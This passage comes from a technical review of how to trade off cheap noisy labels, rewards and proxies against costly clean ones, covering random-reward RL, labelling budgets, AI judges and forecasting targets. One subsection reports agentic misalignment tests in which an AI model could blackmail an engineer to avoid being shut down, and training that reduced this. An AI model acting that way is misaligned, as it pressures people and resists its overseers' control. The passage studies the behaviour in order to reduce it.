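Qwen had clearly seen many MATH-500 questions during pretraining. Clipping favours words that already have high probabilities, including the words of memorised answers, so it can make Qwen more likely to give those answers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's answers to MATH-500 changed less during reinforcement learning with random rewards than with true ones, as we would expect from this explanation.

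Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps to rule out memorised questions, using 700 of each kind for training and 300 for validation. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. The small gains on 5-step problems, which they attributed to learning the answer format, faded on 10-step ones. Reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, as expected when *J* is negative.

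This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach new mathematics. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they strengthen useful habits, because long arithmetic may not benefit from the same habits as competition problems. The reward also changed along with the questions, giving partial credit for close answers. Competition problems written after the model's training would better distinguish memorised answers from useful habits.

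### The "wrong" labels that were right

Shao and colleagues also trained the model on answer keys that were supposed to be wrong. According to a summary quoted by Chandak and colleagues, this raised accuracy by 24.6 points, 4.5 points less than true rewards did. Zhu and Kang checked those keys and found that 16.4% were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the software failed to recognise the reference answer written in a different form. With the right answers removed, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean training.

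The mislabeled keys therefore help explain why wrong answers had seemed almost harmless, but they can't explain the random-reward result, because random rewards don't depend on a key. Wrong keys also hurt Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on problems it could not have memorised. Zhu and Kang included AIME problems from 2025 and AMC problems from 2024, both released after the model's last update.

In tests of a noisy reward, a run with random rewards serves the same purpose as the shuffled-target control described earlier. Shao and colleagues found a gain of 29.1 points with true rewards. Subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 points attributable to the information in the true rewards. Attributing the full gain to the verifier would make its contribution look almost four times as large.

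### Can the rewards be corrected?

The corrected loss from the section on how much one label teaches has a simple counterpart for rewards:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR)/*J*.

Like the corrected loss, the corrected reward averages to the true value, 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, *J* is 0.7, and the two possible rewards become 1.14 and −0.29.

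In standard GRPO, however, this correction does nothing. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant shift or scaling of the rewards. Dividing the advantages by *J* afterwards is equivalent to taking larger steps, which enlarge the noise along with the signal. To do more than that, a correction has to treat some answers differently from others, which requires information about which rewards are likely to be wrong.

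Zhu and Kang tested a more elaborate correction called PGFC, designed for random reward errors. With half of the keys wrong, they gave PGFC the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. It did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. Neither did four other GRPO variants, which changed the clipping, skipped groups with equal rewards or removed other biases. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained with clean keys. On the human errors in BIRD, models trained with PGFC scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on corrected data, and one model did clearly worse with PGFC than with no correction.

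We would expect these failures from the table of *J* values. Even if we know that half of the keys are wrong, we don't know which half. The reward favors the wrong answer on those questions, so a correction that strengthens the signal everywhere also strengthens the reward for wrong answers.

Corrections may work better on the random errors they are designed for, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, random flips lowered the scores of uncorrected models by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, which would leave a correction plenty to recover. But that training omitted clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points. Some of the apparent need for a correction may therefore have come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi also found that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

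Repairing individual rewards has worked better. Rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly fail by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct. In one experiment in the review, repairing such false rejections raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5. The BIRD experiment used people instead of software to make the same kind of repair. One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it. Correcting 600 examples this way raised scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

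## How should a labelling budget be split between many poor labels and few good ones?

If a poor label's errors are random, with error rate *e*, it is worth buying when it costs less than (1 − 2*e*)² times the price of a clean one. If the errors are systematic, the answer also depends on the budget, because poor labels help most when the buyer can afford very few clean ones. The next section covers signals that measure something other than the true label.

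### The price rule

This rule follows from the effective sample size described earlier. The table applies it to a $1,000 budget, using invented prices and assuming random errors. The break-even price is the most a buyer should pay for a label.

| Source | Flip rate | Price | Break-even price | Labels for $1,000 | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | $1.00 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
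| Careful worker | 0.2 | $0.25 | $0.36 | 4,000 | 1,440 |
| Hurried worker | 0.3 | $0.20 | $0.16 | 5,000 | 800 |
| Very poor but cheap source | 0.4 | $0.02 | $0.04 | 50,000 | 2,000 |

The worst labels are the best buy here, and the hurried worker's labels are the only bad buy. Under the rule, splitting the budget is never better than spending it all on one source. Effective sample sizes add up, so every dollar should go to the source that provides the largest effective sample size per dollar. Any reason to mix sources must come from something the rule leaves out, such as systematic errors.

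The rule also leaves out the cost of the items. If each unlabeled item costs 10 cents to obtain, the break-even price at *e* = 0.3 falls from 16 cents to 0.16 × $1.10 − $0.10, or 7.6 cents. At *e* = 0.4 it is negative, so the labels aren't worth using even if they are free. The break-even price is also lower when the inputs are clear-cut, because a clean label is then worth more than the rule assumes.

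Some clean labels are always needed to measure the flip rate, *e*. If 200 clean labels show a flip rate of 30%, the true rate could be from about 24% to 36%, which puts the break-even price of a noisy label between 7 and 28 cents. If the actual price is near the middle of that range, a larger clean sample is needed before placing a large order.

### Label a new item, or the same one again?

Suppose a labeller is right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent. A majority of 25 votes on one item is right 84.6% of the time. That sounds like a good use of 25 votes, but spreading them over more items is worth more:

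| How to spend 25 votes | Accuracy of each label | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 items, 1 vote each | 60% | 1.00 |
| 5 items, 5 votes each | 68.3% | 0.67 |
| 1 item, 25 votes | 84.6% | 0.48 |

However many noisy votes an item receives, together they are worth at most one clean label. Majority voting also discards information, because a 13–12 result and a unanimous one produce the same label.

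Collecting several votes per item is worthwhile when items are expensive or when there are no new ones left to label. In this example, 25 votes per item beat single votes once an item costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a vote. Medical scans easily pass that threshold, unlike sentences from the web.

Buyers can save on repeat labels by stopping once the votes already collected are enough. If labellers are right 70% of the time, the first two votes agree 58% of the time and make a third unnecessary, so a best-of-three vote takes 2.42 votes on average. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that stops collecting votes on an item once its label reaches a chosen confidence. With a budget of 15,000 votes, the method labelled about 50% more items in one setting and 23% more in another.

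### Why testing and training can need different labels

Test sets often have several labels per item. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label for each of many items gives the best chance of identifying the better of two binary classifiers.

Taking *m* votes per item restores some of the gap between the classifiers that is hidden by noise, but the same budget then covers only 1/*m* as many items. To compensate, the margin, 1 − 2*e*, has to grow by a factor of more than √*m*. With three votes it grows by a factor of at most 1.5, which is less than √3 ≈ 1.73. With 25 votes from the 60% labeller it grows from 0.2 to 0.69, a factor of 3.5, but it would need to grow by a factor of more than 5. This argument only compares bounds, and the full proof uses a more precise theory of rare events. A numerical search over nearly five billion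 combinations of settings also found no exception for small test sets.

Collecting one vote per item instead of several can make a large difference. Suppose there are 1,500 votes, each right 75% of the time, and the best classifier is right 85% of the time while the others are right 75% of the time. With one vote on each of 1,500 items, Dorner and Hardt's bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 classifiers. With three votes on each of 500 items, the same formula gives that guarantee for only about 3 classifiers.

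The theorem assumes that labellers do better than chance on every item, that their errors don't favour the worse classifier, and that unlabeled items cost almost nothing. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for a developer who needs to know a classifier's exact accuracy rather than how classifiers rank, because noisy test labels distort the accuracy score.

The result need not hold for training, because a model can fit wrong labels, whereas in a comparison of two fixed classifiers they only add noise to the count. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, illustrated this with the task of identifying senior citizens from age alone. A model that can only choose a cut-off age will place it near 65 despite many wrong labels, but one that can divide the ages into arbitrary regions will create a small region around each mistake, so cleaner labels help it more.

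In tests on 12 datasets with simulated workers who were right 55% of the time, a linear classifier did better with repeated labels than with single labels on five of them, the only five with 100 or more input features. More features make a linear classifier more flexible. Repeating labels also helped most with small budgets. For a decision tree on artificial data, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 4,000 votes when workers were right 55% of the time, and at about 60,000 when they were right 75% of the time.

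That order arises because a few extra votes improve a label a good deal when workers are right 75% of the time, but barely improve it when workers are nearly guessing.

Pretrained language models may behave more like the simple classifiers here. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, which found that for realistic noise, single labels on more items worked better for fine-tuning than repeated labels on fewer items. When workers differ in skill, repeated labels also help to show who is reliable. *REALM* (2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning language models. It assigns each annotator a probability of being right and uses it to give a poor annotator's labels less weight than a good one's.

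### When the best split depends on the budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the best split by varying the share of the budget spent on weak and clean labels. They priced a weak label at $0.10 and a clean one at $1. They trained the student, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels from a model with half a billion parameters and then on clean labels. They used seven binary language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right or whether a sentence is grammatical.

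The results fell into three regimes:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. The alternative was at most 64 clean ones, too few to train on.
- At $256 and $512, a mixture was best. After enough weak labels, another dollar spent on them taught the student less than a dollar spent on clean ones.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only clean labels.

The table gives averages over three of the tasks. Its budgets are about a dollar higher than those in the list, and its last column describes training without the added prompt.

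| Budget | Accuracy | With a two-example prompt | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

In the third column, two solved examples preceded each training question. This raised accuracy by up to 5 points at no extra labelling cost, probably because the examples helped the model use what it had already learned about the task. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the training labels, but little on whether the two examples had clean or weak labels.

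Under the price rule, if errors are random, the budget doesn't affect whether weak labels are worth buying. At 10 cents each, they would be worth buying whenever the flip rate was below 34%, but not above it. Here the better choice did change with the budget, as we would expect if many of the weak model's errors were systematic. The switch to clean labels resembles the crossover point described earlier, except that it also depends on the price of the labels.

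The dollar figures won't carry over to other projects. The weak model had learned from 8,000 clean examples that the budgets don't include, so it stands in for some other cheap source of labels. Mallen and Belrose also have in mind tasks where a clean label costs far more than a dollar, such as finding subtle security flaws in software.

Larger models needed fewer clean labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 256 to 1,024 clean examples were enough to draw out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but weren't reliably enough for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, so weak labels weren't the better choice at any budget, although OpenAI's training may have made this test unusually easy for it. These models are now old. If the trend has continued, clean labels should become the better choice at even smaller budgets for tasks a model has already learned.

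### Ten clean examples per class

Developers who use weak labels usually also have a few clean ones, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared this use with training on the clean labels instead. The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, and eight English datasets whose weak labels came mostly from simple rules, such as keyword matches.

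Without clean labels to guide them, elaborate methods for learning from weak labels did about as well as the weak labels themselves, or worse. With clean labels they did better, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean labels usually beat them once there were about 10 examples per class. For a four-class news dataset, that is 40 clean labels, compared with 96,000 weak ones. Tasks that involve finding names in text needed more, from 50 to about 400 clean sentences.

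Training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones, as Mallen and Belrose later did, was the best simple way to use both. It matched or beat the elaborate methods. With 50 clean examples per class, however, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Performance was best when around 50% of the clean labels agreed with the weak labels for the same examples, and it fell sharply when more than 70% did. An example on which both labels agree can't correct a systematic error and may reinforce it. This suggests spending part of the budget for clean labels on examples where the weak label looks doubtful.

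In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) responded by testing harder tasks, which had many classes, rare classes or a need for expert knowledge. On these tasks, matching weak supervision took 1,000 or more clean labels. The two results are compatible, since the harder tasks resemble the chest X-rays discussed earlier, where weak labels stayed useful for longer. Ten clean labels per class is therefore a reasonable first purchase on an easy task, but weak labels can still be useful on a hard one.

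More recent work on language models studies which labels to buy. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) assigns questions to experts who charge different prices, keeping the total within a fixed budget. *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves a performance guarantee for fine-tuning that uses a confidence test to decide which labels to request, but the proof assumes a linear model of the problem.

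### Combining a clean sample with a model's verdicts

When the aim is to measure a model instead of training one, a small clean sample can correct a large number of cheap verdicts. The standard method is prediction-powered inference:

estimate = (judge's average score on the items without human labels) + (average of human score minus judge's score on the items with both).

Suppose an AI judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. It passes 80% of another 400 answers, but people pass only 72% of those 400. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high, so subtracting 8 from 78 gives an estimate that people would pass 70% of the 10,000. This correction works for systematic errors as well as random ones because it measures the judge's average error directly, but it requires the 400 answers to be a random sample.

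Without the correction, even an accurate judge can rank models wrongly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still overestimate one model's score by 10 points and underestimate another's by 10. If we know only the judge's agreement rate, we can rely on it to rank two models correctly only when they are more than 20 points apart.

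They also proved a limit on the savings. If the judge's verdicts have correlation *ρ* with the true scores, the clean sample counts as at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times its real size, however many verdicts a developer collects. The table gives this factor for a judge that makes mistakes at the same rate on right and wrong answers.

| Judge's accuracy | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 90% of the time |
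|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 5.1 | 2.5 |

If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, using the judge can reduce the number of clean labels needed by at most a factor of 2. For example, if the judge and the model are both right 90% of the time, the judge marks 18% of the answers wrong, but half of those answers are right. A developer who needs 1,000 clean labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

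The proof covers pass-or-fail verdicts, random sampling and unbiased estimates. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when strong judges graded a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The limit also applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they grade. It doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can raise the factor to as much as 4.

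Another approach is to make assumptions about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output.

### Sending the hard items to people

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how many items should go to people, given the prices. The judge scores every item, and people score a random share of them. If *V* is the variance of the human scores and *M* is the judge's mean squared error, the best share is

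√[(judge's price / human price) × *M*/(*V* − *M*)].

For example, suppose a human verdict costs $1 and a judge's verdict costs $0.01. If half the answers are right and the judge errs on 10% of them, *V* = 0.25 and *M* = 0.1, so people should score about 8% of the items. This gives the same precision as human scoring alone for half the money. With a judge that errs on 20%, the saving is only 12%. Above about 25%, the judge should be dropped according to the formula, though the weighted version of prediction-powered inference that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt used would still gain a little from it.

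Another way to save money is to send people the items the judge is most likely to get wrong. The best probability of sending an item to a person is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and items whose expected error is above a certain level should always be sent. For example, if the judge errs on 1% of easy items and 19% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, people should score about 2.6% of the easy items and 11% of the hard ones.

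| How to spend $1,000 | Standard error of the estimated pass rate |
|---|---|
| People score everything | 1.6 points |
| Judge scores everything, people score a random 8% | 1.1 points |
| Judge scores everything, people score more of the hard items | 1.0 points |

Each human correction has to count in inverse proportion to its item's chance of selection. Otherwise the hard items would dominate the estimate.

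Routing can also help in training. When Mallen and Belrose spent the clean-label part of a $257 budget on the examples where their student model's predictions were least confident, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%. The drawback is that nobody can choose those examples until the first stage of training is over.

Nobody knows in advance where a judge will be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that early estimates rest on little data and that a judge's own confidence is an imperfect guide. A judge like labeller B would be confidently wrong about every sarcastic review. If people checked only the items the judge was unsure about, they would never see those errors, so some of the human budget has to go to randomly chosen items that look easy.

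## When is an expensive, noisy signal worth more than a cheap, clean one?

An expensive, noisy signal is worth more than a cheap, clean one when only the expensive one measures what the developer wants, and the developer can afford enough measurements to average out its noise. With fewer measurements, a mixture of the two usually works best. The previous section compared labels that differed in price but measured the same thing. Here, the cheap signal precisely measures only a proxy for what the developer wants.

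### The break-even point

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new version of a chatbot helps its users over several months. An automatic score is available immediately, but it differs from the true benefit by an amount *b*, no matter how often the developer runs it. A follow-up survey is right on average, but individual answers vary around the true benefit with standard deviation *σ*.

The score's squared error is *b*². The average of *n* survey answers has an expected squared error of *σ*²/*n*, which is smaller once

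*n* > *σ*²/*b*².

If *b* = 0.2 and *σ* = 2, the survey needs more than 100 answers to beat the score. If the score's error were half as large, the survey would need more than 400.

### Mixing the two signals

A developer who knew *b* could simply subtract it. More realistically, the developer knows only that such errors average zero across similar decisions, with a standard deviation of *τ*. If the survey average gets a weight of *w* and the score gets 1 − *w*, and their errors are independent, the expected squared error is

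*w*²*σ*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²*τ*².

This is lowest at *w* = *n*/(*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²), where it equals *τ*²/(1 + *nτ*²/*σ*²). The table uses *τ* = 0.2 and *σ* = 2.

| Survey answers | Error of survey alone | Error of score alone | Error of best mixture | Weight on survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 80% |

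In the mixture, the score gets as much weight as *σ*²/*τ*² = 100 survey answers. Using 25 answers alone gives four times the expected squared error of using the score alone, but adding them to the score cuts the score's error by a fifth.

Mixing can be worse than using the survey alone if the developer underestimates the proxy's error. With 100 answers and equal weights, this happens whenever the score is off by more than 0.35. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) therefore treats using the unbiased signal alone as the natural conservative choice.

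### How many measurements to buy

Let *c* be the price of one measurement, and *V* the value in dollars of lowering the squared error by 1. The cost of the remaining error plus the cost of the measurements is lowest at

*n* = *σ*√(*V*/*c*) − *σ*²/*τ*²,

or at zero if this is negative. If *V* is $40,000 in the example, the developer should buy 300 answers at $1 each, 100 at $4 each, and none at $16 or more. At $1, the remaining error costs $400 and the answers cost $300, compared with $1,600 for relying on the score alone.

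The first measurement lowers the squared error by about *τ*⁴/*σ*², so halving the proxy's typical error *τ* makes that reduction sixteen times smaller. Expensive measurements are therefore most useful for questions where the proxy is poor. They also help more when the proxy makes the same error on many decisions, because measuring that error once corrects all of them.

### Only new information counts

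A costly signal can correlate well with the truth and still add little. Suppose the true benefit varies across chatbot versions with a standard deviation of 1. A single survey answer then correlates with it at about 0.45, but the score already contains most of that information. Subtracting the score from the answer leaves the part of the benefit that the score missed, with variance 0.04, plus noise with variance 4. The subtraction therefore lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 1/4 to 1/100.

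A pilot can measure this remaining signal:

1. Choose items at random and collect the proxy for each.
2. Collect two separate sets of costly measurements on the same items, from different people if possible.
3. Predict the costly measurements from the proxy, and subtract the prediction from both sets.
4. Compare what remains. The covariance between the two sets estimates *τ*².

If the remainders don't correlate, the pilot has found no repeatable information that the proxy lacks. But weak signals need a large pilot. In the example, single answers would correlate at only 0.01 after the subtraction, and it would take about 40,000 items to distinguish that from zero. Averaging 25 answers in each set raises the correlation to 0.2, so 100 items are enough, but that still requires 5,000 answers. A pilot of that size makes sense only if its result will guide many later purchases. A smaller one may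 not be reliable. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that methods for correcting a model's labels became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

### Clicks and plays in online experiments

Internet companies face this choice when they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers. The outcome they care about, often called the north star, may move slowly or barely respond to any single change, so they also track faster proxies.

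In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) studied 15 tests with 50 treatment groups at Netflix, using plays as the north star and clicks as the proxy. The effects on clicks varied across groups by about 12 times their standard error, while the effects on plays varied by twice theirs. Chou derived the blend of the two metrics that should increase plays the most if the company launches every change with a significant blended result.

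| Customers per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

As in the survey example, larger samples shift the weight towards the noisy signal. In Chou's model, the blend had the highest expected return at every sample size. Clicks alone still beat plays alone at 25 million customers per group, so tests of that size were still below the break-even point.

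In Chou's simulations, a company relying on the proxy alone was more likely to launch a change with no effect on the north star metric when its tests were larger. Such a change can still affect clicks, and a larger test detects that effect more reliably.

The best proxy also depends on the size of the test, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) points out. A precise proxy is better for a small test, but as tests get larger, it matters more how closely the proxy follows the north star metric.

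Companies often choose a proxy by checking how closely past tests' effects on it matched their effects on the north-star metric. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examined this method using 262 tests and 69 candidate proxies at the retailer Zalando. Only about 10% of the variation in measured north-star effects was real. Both effects were measured on the same customers, so chance differences between groups could make a proxy look better than it was. Provenzano therefore split each test's customers into two halves and compared the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the north-star metric in the other.

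Subtracting the shared error can make the ranking of proxies worse. Suppose the true effects of proxies A and B have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the north star, and shared error adds 1.0 and 0.4. The correction shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the noise from having few past tests unchanged. Ranking them as reliably as before would then take 16 times as many tests.

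In a simulation based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction. This advantage depends on better proxies having more shared error, as they tended to at Zalando. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2%, behind all but one of the corrections.

### Training forecasters on what happened

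A model that forecasts events can learn from outcomes or from prediction market prices. An outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price approximates the event's probability. The price is immediate and precise, but it measures what traders believe.

If a share *p* of similar events happen, a single outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*). For events with a 30% chance, this is 0.21. If the market is consistently off by 5 percentage points on such events, outcomes become the better target after 0.21/0.05² = 84 events. If it is off by 10 points, 21 are enough. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends prices when there are few similar events and outcomes when there are many. It adds that training a model only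 on prices makes it hard to beat the market.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared clean and noisy targets on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one version of a small model for getting close to the right answer. For a second version, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, so that an answer of 70 became 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first version gave the right answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third version, rewarded only for its answer's format, reached 67.5%, so training on the noisy targets was worse than rewarding format alone.

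Levy also trained models on real events. Those trained on outcomes ended up forecasting 50% for everything. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on prices from the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, a prediction market, came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. That comparison treated market prices as the truth, so it couldn't show whether the model forecast more accurately than the market.

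In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation had weakened the outcome-based results. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the reward depends on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Without the division, outcomes further from the forecast move it more, and the upward and downward moves balance at 70%. With the division, if the forecasts in a group are close together, every outcome moves the forecast by about the same amount. Since 70% of the moves are upward, the forecast drifts towards 100%. This would explain overconfidence but not the forecasts of 50%, which Levy attributed to the noise in outcomes.

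Later work shows that outcomes alone can be good targets. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on outcomes and improved its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, by 27%. It then beat a model seven times its size. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used just over 2,100 resolved questions to train a model that searched for its own evidence. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That lead is tiny, but it was widest when the market was undecided and its price therefore provided the least information.

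The main drawback of training on outcomes is often the wait. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system for training forecasters on live events, generates about 2,000 questions a day but can't reward any forecast until the event is settled.

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) directly tested mixing the two signals in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*. They trained a forecaster on 1,244 company mergers and tested it on 404 later ones. The training target combined the deal's outcome with the probability implied by share prices. The market's weight was 0.3 when a deal was announced and fell to zero as the deal approached its conclusion. The scores below are Brier scores (lower is better) that give successful and failed deals equal total weight.

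| Source of forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.229 |
| Market, after calibration | 0.199 |
| Model trained without the market's probabilities | 0.181 |
| Model trained on the mixture | 0.151 |

Outcomes were already the better source here, but adding the market probabilities with a modest weight improved results further. Some of the gain may have come from making the targets less extreme, as in label smoothing. Shuffling the market probabilities between deals would separate that effect from the value of the information they carry.

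### Human judgements and automatic scores

When developers compare two systems that write text, human judgements are noisy and automatic scores are precise but biased. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, used 1,324 pairs of translation systems to estimate how many human judgements are needed to match an automatic score. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, was as accurate as 600 human judgements per system. On summaries, bias alone made even the best automatic score rank the wrong system higher in about 29% of pairs, compared with 9% for BERTScore on translations.

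Human judgements can still be too noisy to show small differences. Wei and Jia calculated that reliably detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgements, even if annotators scored every sentence without error.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) combined the two signals using the prediction-powered inference described in the previous section, but applied it to the difference between the two systems' scores on each input. The saving depends on how well the automatic differences correlate with the human ones. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the human judgements.

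They also found that with an AI judge alone, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human judgements brought that figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human judgements alone.

### A clean signal that was too narrow

A training signal can be clear and plentiful but cover too little of what developers want. In *agentic misalignment* tests, an AI model faces a fictional dilemma in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples to reduce such behaviour.

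| Additional training | Misaligned behaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |

Training on cases close to the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. More of the same data could bring the test result close to perfect without making the model behave as well elsewhere.

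A different dataset, in which users faced the dilemma and the AI advised them, matched the best result in the table with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and did better on a broader assessment. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%.

The experiment shows that extra data can't make up for a target that is too narrow, but it leaves open whether an expensive signal would have been better, because the advice data was also cheap and AI-written. The broader audits have limits too, and Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

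### Where the simple rule breaks down

The simplest form of the rule applies to estimating one number. For a linear model with *d* coefficients, the error from noise is *d* times as large, as shown earlier, so the break-even point rises to *dσ*²/*b*². With 1,000 coefficients and the numbers from the survey example, breaking even takes 100,000 measurements instead of 100. A developer with a limited budget therefore gets more from the expensive signal by training on the proxy and using the expensive signal to correct a few quantities, such as the proxy's average error on each topic.

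Optimisation can also make the proxy less accurate. Clicks may predict the effects of ordinary design changes well, but a team rewarded for clicks may start writing misleading headlines, which raise clicks and lower sales. If this doubles *τ* from 0.2 to 0.4, the break-even point falls from 100 measurements to 25, and the first measurement becomes about 16 times as valuable. A pilot run before training would not detect the change, so developers need to keep collecting some costly measurements on the trained model's outputs.

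Even without optimisation, a proxy's error may depend on how developers set it up. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) had an AI judge mark the same answers with different mixes of accepted and rejected examples in its instructions. Too many accepted examples raised the measured accuracy by up to 26.8 points.

The costly signal may also be biased. If its average is off by *a*, its squared error is *a*² + *σ*²/*n*, and the break-even point becomes *σ*²/(*b*² − *a*²). With *b* = 0.2 and *σ* = 2, a bias of 0.1 raises the break-even point from 100 measurements to 133, and a bias of 0.19 raises it to about 1,000. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, no number of measurements makes the costly signal more accurate. For instance, professional linguists notice problems that crowd workers miss, although Wei and Jia assumed that crowd workers' ratings were unbiased. Real outcomes can also be biased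 if they all come from the same period. Lee and colleagues give the example of a forecaster trained on economic indicators during a boom, which might do badly in a downturn no matter how many indicators it had learned from.

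## Do brain recordings and other costly measurements of people help?

Brain recordings can improve small speech and text models on language tests, and shuffled recordings don't produce the same gain. But on the tests where brain data helps a speech model most, features copied from an ordinary text model help slightly more, without needing a scanner. Evidence about alignment is very thin. Animal recordings have made image classifiers harder to fool, but a test on moral judgement showed no gain, and none of the experiments below measured honesty.

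### Why train a model on brain data?

A rating shows what a person decided but not how. In the research roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose using brain recordings as a form of process supervision, which trains a model on the steps towards an answer as well as on the answer itself. They see most promise where ordinary labels are hard to get, as with moral judgements, a driver's automatic reactions when avoiding an accident, and states that people may conceal, such as malice or insincere flattery.

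Brain recordings and similar measurements are expensive and noisy, so by the previous section's reasoning, they are worth buying only if they contain information that text and ratings lack.

### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active. The scanner typically takes an image every two seconds, and each point in the image, called a voxel, averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp within milliseconds, but the skull blurs them. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes laid directly on the brain. It is fast and precise, but surgeons implant the electrodes only when a patient needs them, and usually remove them within days.

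Mineault and colleagues surveyed how quickly researchers have decoded information from each kind of recording. For comparison, they cite an estimate that many kinds of visible behaviour convey at most 10 bits per second.

| Method | Reported bits per second | Main obstacle to large datasets |
|---|---|---|
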